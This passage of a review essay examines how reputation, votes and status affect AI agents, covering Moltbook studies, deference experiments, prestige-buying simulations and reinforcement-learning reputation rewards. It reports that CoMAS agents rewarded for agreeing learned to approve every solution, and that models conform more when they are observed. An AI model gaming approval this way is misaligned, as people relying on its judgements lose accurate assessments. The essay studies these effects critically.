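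Price and colleagues also found that votes went overwhelmingly to early arrivals. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. Later accounts had less time to collect votes, and the earliest may have been better. Even so, a newcomer who used upvotes to look for the most helpful agents would mostly have found the earliest ones.

Moltbook was smaller by spring. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) counted 3,479 authors over 15 days in April and May, compared with about 120,000 in the Passau data. A tenth of them wrote 78% of the posts, and Cha and Kim could not verify that all the accounts were non-human. Members of a smaller community who meet repeatedly might judge one another better, but the study did not use votes to test this.

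Studies also disagree on whether votes change what agents post later. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that they do not, while *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents moved towards the kinds of content others upvoted.

### Do agents defer to status?

A judgement matters only if it changes how others treat the judged agent. In Willer's experiments, high contributors gained influence over the other players. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, examined whether status brings influence among language models. It adapts a 1972 experiment from the research tradition that Willer's theory builds on. In that experiment, people doing a visual task deferred to their partner more often when they believed the partner held a higher military rank.

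In Barkett's version, two models separately rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each model received both ratings and information about its partner's status, and could then revise its own rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Each condition had about 500 trials. The first two rows of the table pair two copies of GPT-4.1 nano. The other rows pair GPT-4.1 nano, as the first model, with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

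| Pair | Status | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Same model | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Different models | Stronger senior, weaker junior | 37% | 78% |
| Different models | Stronger junior, weaker senior | 77% | 74% |
| Different models | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Different models | No information | 76% | 75% |

Between identical models, the junior copy deferred 35 percentage points more often than the senior one, although neither was better at the task. The size of the gap depended on how the instructions described status. In a pilot study, Barkett described only the models' credentials and expertise, and the gap was a statistically insignificant 6 points. The larger gap appeared when the instructions named a senior expert and a junior trainee and stated whose judgement took precedence. The models seem to have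 been obeying an instruction about rank more than forming an opinion of their partner.

Barkett concludes that capability overrides status when the agents are different models. Making the weaker model senior did not reverse the hierarchy, and both models deferred about three quarters of the time. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of which one is more capable.

The results don't require that explanation. When the models had equal status or no information about status, the stronger and weaker models deferred to each other about equally often. If they had recognised the difference in capability, the weaker one should have deferred more. Deference may have been higher in mixed pairs because different models disagree more often than two copies of the same model. When two copies give the same rating, neither can move towards the other.

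GPT-3.5 Turbo also deferred between 74% and 78% of the time whatever its rank, so it may have ignored the labels. GPT-4.1 nano did respond to them, mainly by keeping its own rating when it was labelled senior. The thesis therefore shows that a label can make one model defer less, but it is weak evidence that real ability outweighs a false label. It also tested only two small OpenAI models on one task, and newer models may respond differently.

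Barkett's instructions assigned the models their status, so the thesis can't show whether agents would defer to a peer that had earned its status by contributing. But the failure of credentials alone is a bad sign for karma, because a score beside an agent's name resembles a credential more than an order. Other agents may not respond to the score unless their instructions explain how it should affect their behavior.

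### Cheap votes and costly tests

The usual reason for leaving judging to others is that it burdens the judge, and Willer's argument removes that reason. On Moltbook the burden was already close to zero. An upvote takes an agent far less work than a comment, yet agents wrote millions of comments that hardly anyone voted on. They seem to have held back less because they had a reason to avoid judging than because nothing prompted them to do it. People don't need an outside prompt, because they can't help forming opinions of those around them.

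A checklist could prompt agents to vote, but their votes are useful only if they distinguish good contributions from bad ones. An agent that upvotes everything it reads rewards a false warning as much as a true one. Such votes would give contributors no more reason to be useful than if nobody voted.

For many collective goods, judging a contribution takes work. The surest way to find out whether a fix in a knowledge store is correct is to run it, which uses the tester's computing time but helps every later reader. Second-order free riding, in which agents leave the judging to others, therefore returns where judgements would be most useful. Stack Overflow addresses this by giving reputation for verification, but that works only if the agents or their owners want the reputation, and somebody still has to check that the tests were run.

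## Whether recognition changes what an agent does next

In Willer's Study 4, people who learned that others respected them went on to give more. They could remember and enjoy the praise, and it may have made them care more about the group. A language model can't carry praise from one conversation to the next by itself, because using the model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. An upvote therefore needs some other way to affect what an agent does later. It might appear in the text the agent is reading or in a memory the agent saved earlier, become part of the model's later training, or lead an operator to change the agent.

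### Text in the current context

Telling an agent "your last fix worked for 40 agents" could change what it does next. Models do write differently when told they have an audience. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), they used a more varied vocabulary when told that university researchers were observing them than when told that nobody was. Mentioning an audience also made their messages longer. This resembles how people behave when watched, though longer messages don't necessarily help anyone.

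Agents can also fail to use what they read. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) describes a tournament in which agents repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs. Some agents could see what their peers had chosen and earned. A well-designed program with no language model could use this information to earn more, but agents running on the small model GPT-OSS-20B earned only about half as much per token with it as without it. Their lower earnings weren't simply the result of copying bad choices. An agent could overlook praise in the same way, although the tournament tested peers' results rather than praise.

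On Moltbook, many agents probably never saw how others received their posts. Until about 1 March, the site's checklist had no step for looking at replies, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that authors did not take part in 91.4% of the discussions under their own posts. Recognition that an agent never reads can't directly influence what it does next, even if the agent would have responded to it.

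### A stored memory

An agent with a memory can save a note about how others received its work and load that note next time, but it also has to learn the right lesson. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) divides this into interpreting the feedback and identifying which earlier decisions led to it. If an agent posts a warning, a joke and a bug fix, and its karma rises by 30 overnight, it can't tell from the total which of the three to repeat.

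Memory can change an agent's behavior a great deal when the feedback is more informative than a karma score. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a set of finance tasks, an agent running on Claude could edit its own memory between attempts. It failed all ten tasks at first but passed every one after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. In the latest round, it edited its memory in 115 of 155 learning steps. But this agent was trying to pass, and it received grades and a diagnostic report after every attempt. A karma score contains far less information, and an agent may have no reason to want a higher one.

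*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that many deployed agents have little or no memory between sessions. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* lists memory as one of the platform's features. Both may be right about some agents, because OpenClaw can keep memory files, but what goes into them depends partly on the owner's set-up.

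In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. The agents' checklist included saving the time of their latest visit but not how others had responded to their posts. The study tested the effect of memory with four agents, two that kept logs of their sessions and two that lost their files after each session. Of the two agents free to follow their own judgement, the one with memory took part in eight communities and the one without it in five. Of the two that had to check every action first, the one with memory took part in four and the one without it in eleven. With only one agent in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. The study didn't measure how agents responded to votes, and Wilson and colleagues consider a week too short to observe reputations forming.

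If an agent has no memory between sessions, praise can affect only the session in which the agent reads it. A platform could make up for this by showing agents their standing and how they earned it at the start of every session.

### Later training

A developer can also train a model further on its past behavior, adjusting its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The agent then doesn't need to remember the reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) did this with games such as Avalon, in which players try to work out each other's hidden roles. The agents played full games, trained on the results and played again. They learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly counted their influence on those votes.

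What agents learn this way depends on what the reward measures. Training a model on upvotes would teach it to attract upvotes, which would help a knowledge store only if useful entries attracted more upvotes than less useful ones.

The votes an agent receives don't change its model unless somebody uses them in training, which most operators who rent a commercial model can't do themselves. A developer might train a later model on a platform's posts and scores, but this would change every agent running on that model, including those that never contributed. That could make agents in general more helpful, but it would not reward the agent that had helped.

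### An operator who reacts to the score

The last way recognition can change what an agent does is through its human operator, who may see a score rise and tell the agent to post more, give it a larger budget or copy its instructions to other agents. Operators can change an agent's behavior a great deal. Wilson and colleagues gave some of their agents different personality files, which OpenClaw loads at the start of a session, while keeping the model and checklist the same. The agent with the default file averaged 92 words per post or comment, one told to speak rarely averaged 9, and one designed to explain things averaged 261.

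Recognition can't change an agent's behavior this way either if nobody looks at the score. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended. Many owners may have lost interest, but the figure doesn't show whether low scores contributed.

Operators can also make agents appear to respond to recognition. If operators switched off unpopular agents and kept popular ones running, the popular agents would later post more than the unpopular ones, even if no agent had ever read its score.

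### Posting after a popular post

Two studies of Moltbook looked at whether recognition affects agents' behavior, but did not try to identify how. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed about 148,000 agents from 27 January to 28 February. They conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards and post more after receiving many upvotes.

For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated

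output shift ratio = posts after the most upvoted post / all posts

Feng and colleagues interpret a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the agent became more active after its greatest success. Among the roughly 45,000 agents with positive karma and at least one upvoted post, the average ratio fell from about 0.6 for those with the most karma to about 0.35 for those with a karma of around 5. Below that level of karma, the ratio varied too much to show a trend.

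The trouble is that 0.5 is the wrong baseline. Suppose votes have no effect on posting, and any of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be its most popular. On average, half of the other posts come afterwards, so the expected ratio is

(n − 1) / 2n

| Posts by the agent | Expected ratio if votes have no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 20 | 48% |
| 100 | 50% |

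Agents in the data wrote seven posts on average. A ratio of 35% is about what chance would produce for an agent with three or four posts, so it doesn't show that less popular agents became discouraged. If agents with more karma also tended to post more, some of the trend would appear even if no agent responded to votes.

Chance alone can't explain a ratio of 60%, so the most popular posts tended to come early. But an early success doesn't have to cause the later posts. If an agent posts once a day for ten days and its most popular post comes on day four, its ratio is 60% even though its pace never changed. Early successes were likely on Moltbook because older posts had more time to collect votes.

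Posting also increased for reasons unrelated to praise, such as the more frequent check-ins that Moltbook introduced on 5 February. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts to create units of a token called mbc-20, which made up 96% of that day's posts. Such posts were 57% of the whole dataset, and the ratio counts them like any others. If an agent had one popular post in early February and then began creating tokens automatically, the ratio would make it seem that the popular post had led it to post much more.

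High karma could even be a result of continued posting rather than its cause. Karma accumulates, so an agent that keeps posting after its most popular post has more chances to add to its total.

The before-and-after ratio therefore can't show that upvotes caused agents to post more. A better test would compare the change in each agent's daily posting rate after a popular post with the change for similar agents whose posts on the same day were less popular. Better still, researchers could give upvotes to randomly chosen agents, as Restivo and van de Rijt did with barnstars on Wikipedia.

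### Whether agents repeat what was popular

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested whether agents' later posts became more like the ones others had upvoted. Its data cover 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors. They end on 8 February, just before the burst of token posts, and exclude any post repeated more than 1,000 times.

The study divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. In each group, it picked out the three posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. Software converted every post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that the study could measure the distance between the average meanings of different sets of posts. It then calculated

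net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

Each change is measured from the agent's current ten posts to its next ten. Suppose the distance from the high-scoring posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, while the distance from the low-scoring posts rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Net progress is then 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10, and the agent has moved towards what was popular.

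As a baseline, the study shuffled the scores within each group and repeated the calculation. This kept ordinary drift in an agent's topics but removed the connection between a post and its score. The real results centered on zero and overlapped almost completely with the shuffled ones. The same was true when the study compared wording instead of meaning.

Commenting on other agents' posts had no visible effect on what an agent posted later, either. The study compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the results were similar for random posts from the same day.

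This is a much better test than the output shift ratio, but it could still miss a real effect. Many Moltbook posts received no upvotes, so an agent's three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts may often have differed by a vote or two at most. Real scores would then be little more informative than shuffled ones. The test also needs at least 20 posts from an agent, while the average author had written about seven. And if agents didn't read their scores, the result is weak evidence of what they would do if they did.

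### More of the same?

Both conclusions could be true, because Feng and colleagues measured how much agents posted, while the socialization study measured what they posted about. An encouraged agent might post more about the same topics.

People may respond to awards in a similar way. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) gave awards to Reddit users and compared their posts over the next 12 hours with those of a control group. The awards had almost no visible effect on tone, analytical style, or emotional and moral language. The only significant change was that posts became less positive after an award from a bot that said it had chosen the recipient by lottery. An agent whose content doesn't change in response to votes is therefore not obviously less responsive to recognition than a person. Barnstars, however, did affect how much Wikipedia editors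 contributed.

Feng and colleagues also report a change in content. Among 9,214 agents with a written persona and at least three posts, the average similarity between posts and persona fell from 0.345 before the most popular post to 0.256 after it. This doesn't contradict the other study, because an agent can move away from its persona without moving towards what was popular. But the comparison has no baseline from agents without similar success, and elsewhere in the paper, agents' similarity to their personas declines over their first week anyway. Token posts could also lower the similarity, because they consist of code that resembles few personas.

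There is fairly good evidence that votes didn't change what agents posted, at least for active agents in the first two weeks, but weak evidence that votes increased posting. Neither study measured contributions to a collective good. The ratio counts a token post as much as a useful warning, even though a flood of token posts makes the shared feed worse for everyone else.

### Prestige goods in a simulated town

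A simulation offers much clearer evidence that recognition can change agents' choices. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) created 50 agents with the personas of people in Los Angeles, all running on the model Gemma-3-27B. The agents had different amounts of money and could bid for food, gadgets, clothing and accessories in five market rounds a day for five days.

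In the social condition, each agent also went on a first date with a new partner every evening. It read a description of something its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two talked for 80 turns. These conversations went into their memories and could affect what they bought the next day. In the control condition, agents had the same number of market rounds but no dates or other daily events. Adding the daily events without the dates made little difference.

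The table shows how often agents chose prestige goods. In the last column, the dates continued but sellers couldn't raise their prices. The bottom row comes from a separate simulation in which agents could make a large public donation to charity, make a small anonymous one or refuse.

| Measure | No dates | Dates | Dates, fixed prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases that were prestige goods, real brands | 21% | 35% | 48% |
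| Bids that were for prestige goods, real brands | 12% | 31% | 45% |
| Purchases that were prestige goods, invented brands | 18% | 29% | Not tested |
| Bids that were for prestige goods, invented brands | 19% | 33% | Not tested |
| Choices that were large public donations | 26% | 35% | Not tested |

The dates also drove up prices. In one run, the price of a Beanie Baby toy rose from $9 to $200. Demand for Labubu, a collectible doll, increased as its price rose, whereas agents bought less food and fewer gadgets when those became more expensive. Agents bought even more prestige goods when prices couldn't rise, so high prices were not what made these goods attractive.

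Because the brands were invented, the agents weren't just recalling which real brands are famous. But the names, prices and advertisements still resembled those of luxury goods, and a model that has read a great deal about luxury can guess that a "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" is meant to signal status. Using invented brands therefore can't show that the agents' interest in prestige came from anywhere other than human text.

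The donation choices are the simulation's closest equivalent to contributing to a collective good. In one example, agents chose between giving $100 with a place on a "Wall of Champions" and giving $20 anonymously. Social life made the large public gift more common, but because the larger gift was also the public one, the result doesn't show whether agents became more generous or more interested in being seen.

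### Imitating status seeking or valuing status

The agents may have behaved as people in their position would, based on what the model had learned from human writing and what they had seen on their dates. Alternatively, they may have valued status and bought goods to get it.

Cross and colleagues favor the first reading. They regard status symbols as learned conventions, and their agents' instructions encouraged imitation. Before acting, each agent considered what kind of situation it was in, what kind of person it was, and what a person like that would do. An agent reasoning this way might buy a watch without wanting anyone to admire it.

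The experiment can't rule out the second reading, because the dates changed two things at once. Agents saw their partners' clothes, and their partners saw theirs. Future simulations could separate these by letting an agent see its partner's clothes while hiding its own. If the agent then bought just as many prestige goods, it would seem to be following examples rather than seeking admiration. If it bought fewer, being seen must matter. Even that wouldn't prove that the agent valued status, since it might be imitating people who dress up for an audience.

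People often defer to someone with prestige in one field on unrelated matters, but Barkett found no such effect in two small language models. That result fits better with agents following cues in a text than with agents having a general desire for rank.

We would learn more from what an agent gives up for recognition. In Huberman and colleagues' card game, students gave up a little expected money for a chance of applause. If an agent with no human persona and no prospect of help in return kept giving up part of its assigned goal for praise, its behavior would be harder to explain as role-playing. The simulated shoppers don't provide this evidence, because they were told to act like their characters.

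### When imitation is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an agent wants admiration or is playing the part of a helpful colleague. A researcher simulating a human market needs agents that behave like people, whatever produces the behavior. A correct fix improves a knowledge store equally in either case.

Imitation may even be easy to direct. Cross and colleagues later added "influencer" agents, which called mainstream luxury inauthentic and praised other goods. When they praised a vintage film camera, it attracted 54 bids on the final day of one run, more than any other item. Influencers on a shared platform might similarly make it prestigious to test other agents' fixes. They could also make something useless prestigious. In another of the simulations, socializing changed the color agents chose for a profile banner.

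Imitation is much less dependable when agents are trained to maximise their own payoffs. Suppose an agent has learned from human text to help when others will praise it. If helping lowers its payoff by 1 point and praise adds nothing, training makes refusal more likely. The habit can survive if praise leads others to give the agent help worth more than 1 point, but then that help sustains the habit and praise serves only as a signal.

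Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. When Zhu and colleagues told agents to maximise their own payoffs in a game with a known end, GPT-4o Mini kept helping if others could gossip about it, but the reasoning models almost never did. Better reasoning may have let the goal override habits learned from people, though the models also differed in other ways. Competition can also have this effect, because operators who keep switching to whichever agents earn more will gradually drop those that give up earnings for praise.

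Training that counted only task payoffs could weaken an agent's real desire for admiration as readily as a habit of imitating people who have that desire. Recognition is more likely to keep its influence if the agent is also optimised for it, which a designer can arrange by adding a reward for good standing.

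## Building the wish for a good reputation into an agent

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. Part of the reward comes from the task, and whoever trains an agent can add an intrinsic reward for something the task itself doesn't reward. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added an intrinsic reward for reputation and compared the agents with 120 people who played the same game.

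### A river that someone has to clean

The game, called Clean Up, puts five players on a small map with an orchard and a river. Players score by collecting apples. Pollution keeps building up in the river, which slows apple growth and eventually stops it. Any player can clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing and takes time away from collecting apples. Apple growth is the collective good, and a free rider is a player who stays in the orchard.

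Free riding was tempting for human players in Clean Up. When all five players did a fair amount of cleaning, they collected about 372 apples each, but a player who left the cleaning to the other four collected about 466. When nobody cleaned much, players collected about 110 each, while a lone cleaner averaged 150. Universal free riding therefore looks less stable in Clean Up than in the public goods game, where a lone contributor always loses.

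The participants played in 24 groups, and each group played seven two-minute rounds in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of them had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one. Players could fine one another in both conditions.

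Hughes and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. Agents in the anonymous condition still received information about how much the others had cleaned, but with a lot of random error added.

| Group average per round | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
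| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

People and agents played with different settings, so only comparisons between conditions are meaningful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that anonymity "destroys" cooperation, which seems too strong a claim for the human groups. Anonymous human groups did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points. The agents depended more on being identifiable, since their anonymous groups did 71% as much cleaning and earned 56% as many points.

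The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate. Groups could instead have divided the river into territories, but both people and agents kept to separate areas less when they were identifiable. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to learn, because a player in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river will soon see fewer apples, whereas five players exploring at random are unlikely to stay in five separate areas. Turn taking statistically accounted for almost half of the agents' gain in points and about 29% of the people's, so identifiability may have helped groups to organise the cleaning as well as to do more of it.

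People said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8 when they were not). But the bars also showed them whom to fine and whose turn it was, so a wish for esteem is only one possible reason for the difference. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that concern for reputation necessarily drives human cooperation in the game.

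### What an agent loses by falling behind

The agents' intrinsic reward depends on how much each has recently cleaned compared with the group average:

intrinsic reward = −α × (shortfall below the average) − β × (excess above the average)

The values of α and β differ slightly between agents and average about 2.7 and 0.18. Suppose the group's average contribution is 10. An agent that contributes 6 is 4 short and loses 2.7 × 4 = 10.8. An agent that contributes 14 is 4 over and loses 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. Falling short is therefore 15 times as bad as exceeding the average by the same amount, and only an agent that contributes exactly 10 loses nothing.

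If the average stays at 10, each unit of cleaning up to that level saves an agent 2.7. Cleaning is then worthwhile as long as the agent loses less than 2.7 in apples per unit. Beyond 10, the agent loses apples and another 0.18 for each unit of cleaning.

An agent must keep cleaning to maintain its record. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to the record, but the record shrinks by 3% at every step, so half of any contribution is gone after about 23 steps, and a round lasts 1,000. An agent that returns to the orchard soon falls behind those still cleaning, which may be another reason the agents took turns.

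The same arithmetic applies at any average, including zero. If nobody cleans, everyone matches the average and nobody loses anything. An agent that starts cleaning gives up time in the orchard and also loses a little for exceeding the average. The formula discourages agents from doing less than the group average, but it doesn't score a hard-working group any higher than an idle one.

The agents learned to clean anyway, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the term "nudging the learning dynamics" so that the population discovers cleaning. By the end of training, the intrinsic reward was small compared with the reward from apples, so the agents were not cleaning for its own sake.

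The formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose four agents have done no cleaning and the fifth, while exploring at random, builds up a contribution of 10. The average contribution is 2, so each idle agent loses 5.4 and the cleaner loses 1.44. The idle agents can reduce their losses by cleaning, and once enough of them do, apples grow, which gives all five another reason to keep the river clean.

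The agents in the anonymous condition had the same intrinsic reward but less accurate information. The gap between the two conditions therefore measures the value of accurate information, not the value of wanting a good reputation. The evidence that this wish matters is that most learning agents without an addition like it never cooperate in Clean Up.

### Status seeking or conformity?

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) presented the same formula and experiment in an earlier version of the study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. They described the term as mainly an aversion to having a lower reputation than one's peers, and compared it to models in which individuals measure themselves against group norms. The 2025 paper instead interprets the term as competitive altruism, or rivalry in generosity.

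The earlier description fits the formula better. A competitive altruist would want to be above average, but these agents lose reward when they are. Hughes and colleagues justify the loss as a dislike of being exploited by free riders, which is plausible in people. But an agent that wants to do its share, and slightly dislikes doing more, is conforming to its group. It would be satisfied if all five players contributed equally, whereas an agent that wanted high rank would not.

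A wish to conform may be a better motive for a designer to install than a wish to rank highly, because every member of a group can match the average at once, while only a few can rank highly. However, conforming agents have no reason to improve on a low average.

The model also leaves out much of what reputation means in human groups. No agent forms an opinion of another, and a good record doesn't entitle an agent to help from others. Software counts each agent's cleaning, and the agent's reward depends on the count. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that all the agents must already share a norm of cleaning the river. In practice, the designer sets that norm by choosing cleaning as the behavior to count.

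### A reward that rises with esteem

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) gives agents something closer to a wish for esteem. Agents rate one another from −1 to 1 based on what they have seen, and may share these ratings with others nearby or with everyone. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus its average rating, so it always gains from being better regarded.

In one test, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in randomly changing groups of up to five. Agents with the reputation reward cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without it consistently defected.

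The size of the reward largely explains this result. Defecting in this game earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the others do, but moving from the worst possible reputation to the best adds 2 points to every round. Even in a population of defectors, a lone cooperator can gain up to 1 point from its reputation, enough to make up for the point it gives up. Under Hughes and colleagues' formula, the same agent would lose points both in the game and through the formula. But when everyone defects, Wu's agents penalise no one, because they give a defector a bad rating only if they were cooperating with it themselves.

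Anagnou and Salge (2026) make a related criticism in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They argue that when experiments tell language-model agents what to maximise, the results follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter chose. This criticism matters less for a designer who wants cooperation, since the purpose of adding a reward is to make cooperation worthwhile.

Wu also tested a shared resource in the game Harvest, where ten agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby and not at all where none remain. Agents earned a bad rating for taking one of the last two apples in view and a good one for leaving it. The average return was above 110 with the reputation reward and about 50 without it. Sharing opinions with the whole population gave the highest return, but it was split less equally. Wu suggests that agents with bad reputations became easy targets for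 a beam that temporarily removes a player from the game. As in Clean Up, the designer wrote the rules for what deserves a good rating, and the agents always reported their opinions truthfully.

Small changes to the formula can reverse its effect. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an earlier method called LR2 discourages unreturned help more as an agent's reputation improves, because it multiplies the agent's payoff by a number that rises with its reputation. If an agent gives up 0.1 to help a partner and gets nothing back, its reward falls by the full 0.1 with a perfect reputation but by only 0.05 with a neutral one.

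### Learning that a reputation is useful

Song and colleagues question whether designers need to build in a wish for a good reputation. They argue that an intrinsic reward for reputation assumes a norm already exists, and that this assumption makes agents less able to adapt to new settings. Their method, COOPER, lets agents learn from the game's payoffs how to judge others and how to act on those judgements.

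Ten COOPER agents playing a donation game learned to cooperate, while agents trained with a standard algorithm ended up defecting. This fits the theory of indirect reciprocity, which doesn't require a wish for esteem. But COOPER does have built-in social tendencies, because a separate training term pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours'. The norms that emerged were also odd. In one network, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with. And since the agents dealt with one partner at a time, the results provide little evidence about collective goods.

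An intrinsic reward may still be useful because the benefits of a reputation are hard to learn from experience. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that the feedback is delayed, diffuse and dependent on how other agents make decisions. An agent that helps someone now may receive help from a stranger much later, with no sign that the two events are connected. An intrinsic reward can arrive straight away, so it could lead an agent to behavior that would benefit it in the long run but that it would otherwise struggle to discover.

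### Who would install it?

Human players who free-rode while four others cleaned collected about 25% more apples than players in groups where everyone cleaned. An operator with an agent in such a group would therefore gain by removing the agent's wish for a good reputation, as long as the other agents kept theirs. If every operator did this, nobody would clean the river. Operators therefore face their own social dilemma when they choose what to build into their agents.

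Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested how selection affects social motives. They gave each agent an intrinsic reward that depended on how well all five players in its group had recently done. Successful versions of this reward spread through a population of 50 agents with small random changes, so the motive could become more or less generous over time.

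When agents were grouped at random and motives spread according to each agent's own success, the agents did no better in Clean Up than agents with no social motive, whose groups earned almost nothing. In Harvest, they did only moderately better than agents with no social motive. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the motives evolving selfishly.

Two changes made the motives work. The first was to group the most cooperative agents together, so that free riders mostly met other free riders. This did not help agents without a social motive. The second was to give all five players the same motive and let it spread according to how well the whole group did. Groups then did about as well as those whose social motive researchers had designed by hand, even though the players were chosen at random.

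These motives concerned other players' rewards, not reputation, and nobody gave extra help to agents with good reputations. A wish for a good reputation might survive better on a platform where a good record brings benefits. If those benefits exceeded what an agent gave up by contributing, as in Panchanathan and Boyd's example, its operator would have a selfish reason to install the wish, especially if the agent would otherwise overlook benefits that come later. The wish would hurt the operator only when it led the agent to contribute more than its reputation was worth, for example just before the platform closed.

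Where agents don't gain from a good reputation, someone has to consider the whole group's results. A company that runs all the agents on a joint task can do this, because it receives the gains from every agent's contributions. A developer whose model runs most of the agents on a platform might do so too if its customers noticed the improvement. A platform with many independent operators could admit only agents that want a good reputation, but that would be outside enforcement, applied to the agents' design instead of their conduct. Grouping cooperative agents together would be less intrusive, though it requires a reliable sign of which agents are cooperative, and Wang and colleagues note that agents in these games can't normally observe one.

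An agent could also be given a motive that is harder to exploit. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), simulated agents consider mainly their own payoffs when their neighbours have poor reputations, but give more weight to their neighbours' payoffs when those reputations are good. Such an agent would give up less for free riders than one that always cared about the group, so its operator would have less to lose by installing the motive.

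### Approval without usefulness

Agents that want a good reputation will pursue whatever raises it, which may not be what the group needs. The agents' version of Clean Up largely avoids this problem, because removing pollution always makes apples grow faster. In the version people played, apples already grew at full speed once less than 30% of the river was polluted. Cleaning beyond that point didn't make apples grow any faster at that moment, but it still raised the cleaner's bar. On a knowledge store, where even trivial posts might earn credit, the gap between what improves an agent's reputation and what helps the group could be much wider.

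Researchers have begun to train language-model agents on one another's responses. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one method that uses a public-goods reward to discourage free riding, and others that reward agents for correcting or persuading each other in a discussion. Rewarding persuasion is risky because an agent can persuade others of something false.

One of these methods directly compares approval with usefulness. In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on maths, coding and science problems. One agent proposed a solution, another looked for mistakes in it, and a third read both and gave a score from 1 to 3. The solver received the whole reward for a score of 3, the critic received it all for a score of 1, and they split it equally for a score of 2. No outside grader checked the answers during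 training.

The trained agents improved on all seven benchmarks. They gained between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points when answering alone, and as much as 19.8 points on one benchmark when working together.

Xue and colleagues then removed the scoring step in a version with two agents. The critics' verdicts determined the solver's reward directly, and critics earned reward by agreeing with one another. The agents learned to approve every solution. Their average reward rose from about 0.8 towards the maximum of 1, while their performance fell below that of the untrained model. Removing the critics instead also made the agents perform worse than the untrained model, but those agents became increasingly harsh judges.

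Approval was useful in the original design because critics could gain by finding mistakes. Upvotes on a platform like Moltbook lack this safeguard, since an agent loses nothing by approving a bad post. A designer would do better to reward contributions that independent testers confirm, and to give some reward to testers who find faults.

### Whether the wish lasts after training

CoMAS agents receive their peers' scores only during training. Anagnou and Salge argue that this kind of training leaves a model acting as though approval mattered to it, even after the rewards stop. Other agents can use this tendency to sustain contributions only if the model's behaviour still depends on how they react. If it doesn't, the model has learned at most a useful habit rather than a wish for a good reputation.

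Anagnou and Salge would tell the two apart by what an agent does, not what it writes, because a language-model agent may apologise and promise to improve without changing its behaviour. An operator could also put the wish for a good reputation in the agent's instructions, but it would last only as long as that text stays in the model's context.

Some models may already respond to the prospect of being judged. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models took part in a simulated meeting, heard their peers argue for one option, and then voted. Models were more likely to vote with their peers when their names were attached to their votes, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with them. Five of the six models conformed in this way.

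A designer could build on that tendency, but it has the same limitation as the reward in Clean Up, because the models moved towards whatever their peers favoured. When others can see its record, such a model might contribute more among agents that contribute, but it might just as easily contribute less among free riders.

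## What a reputation record depends on

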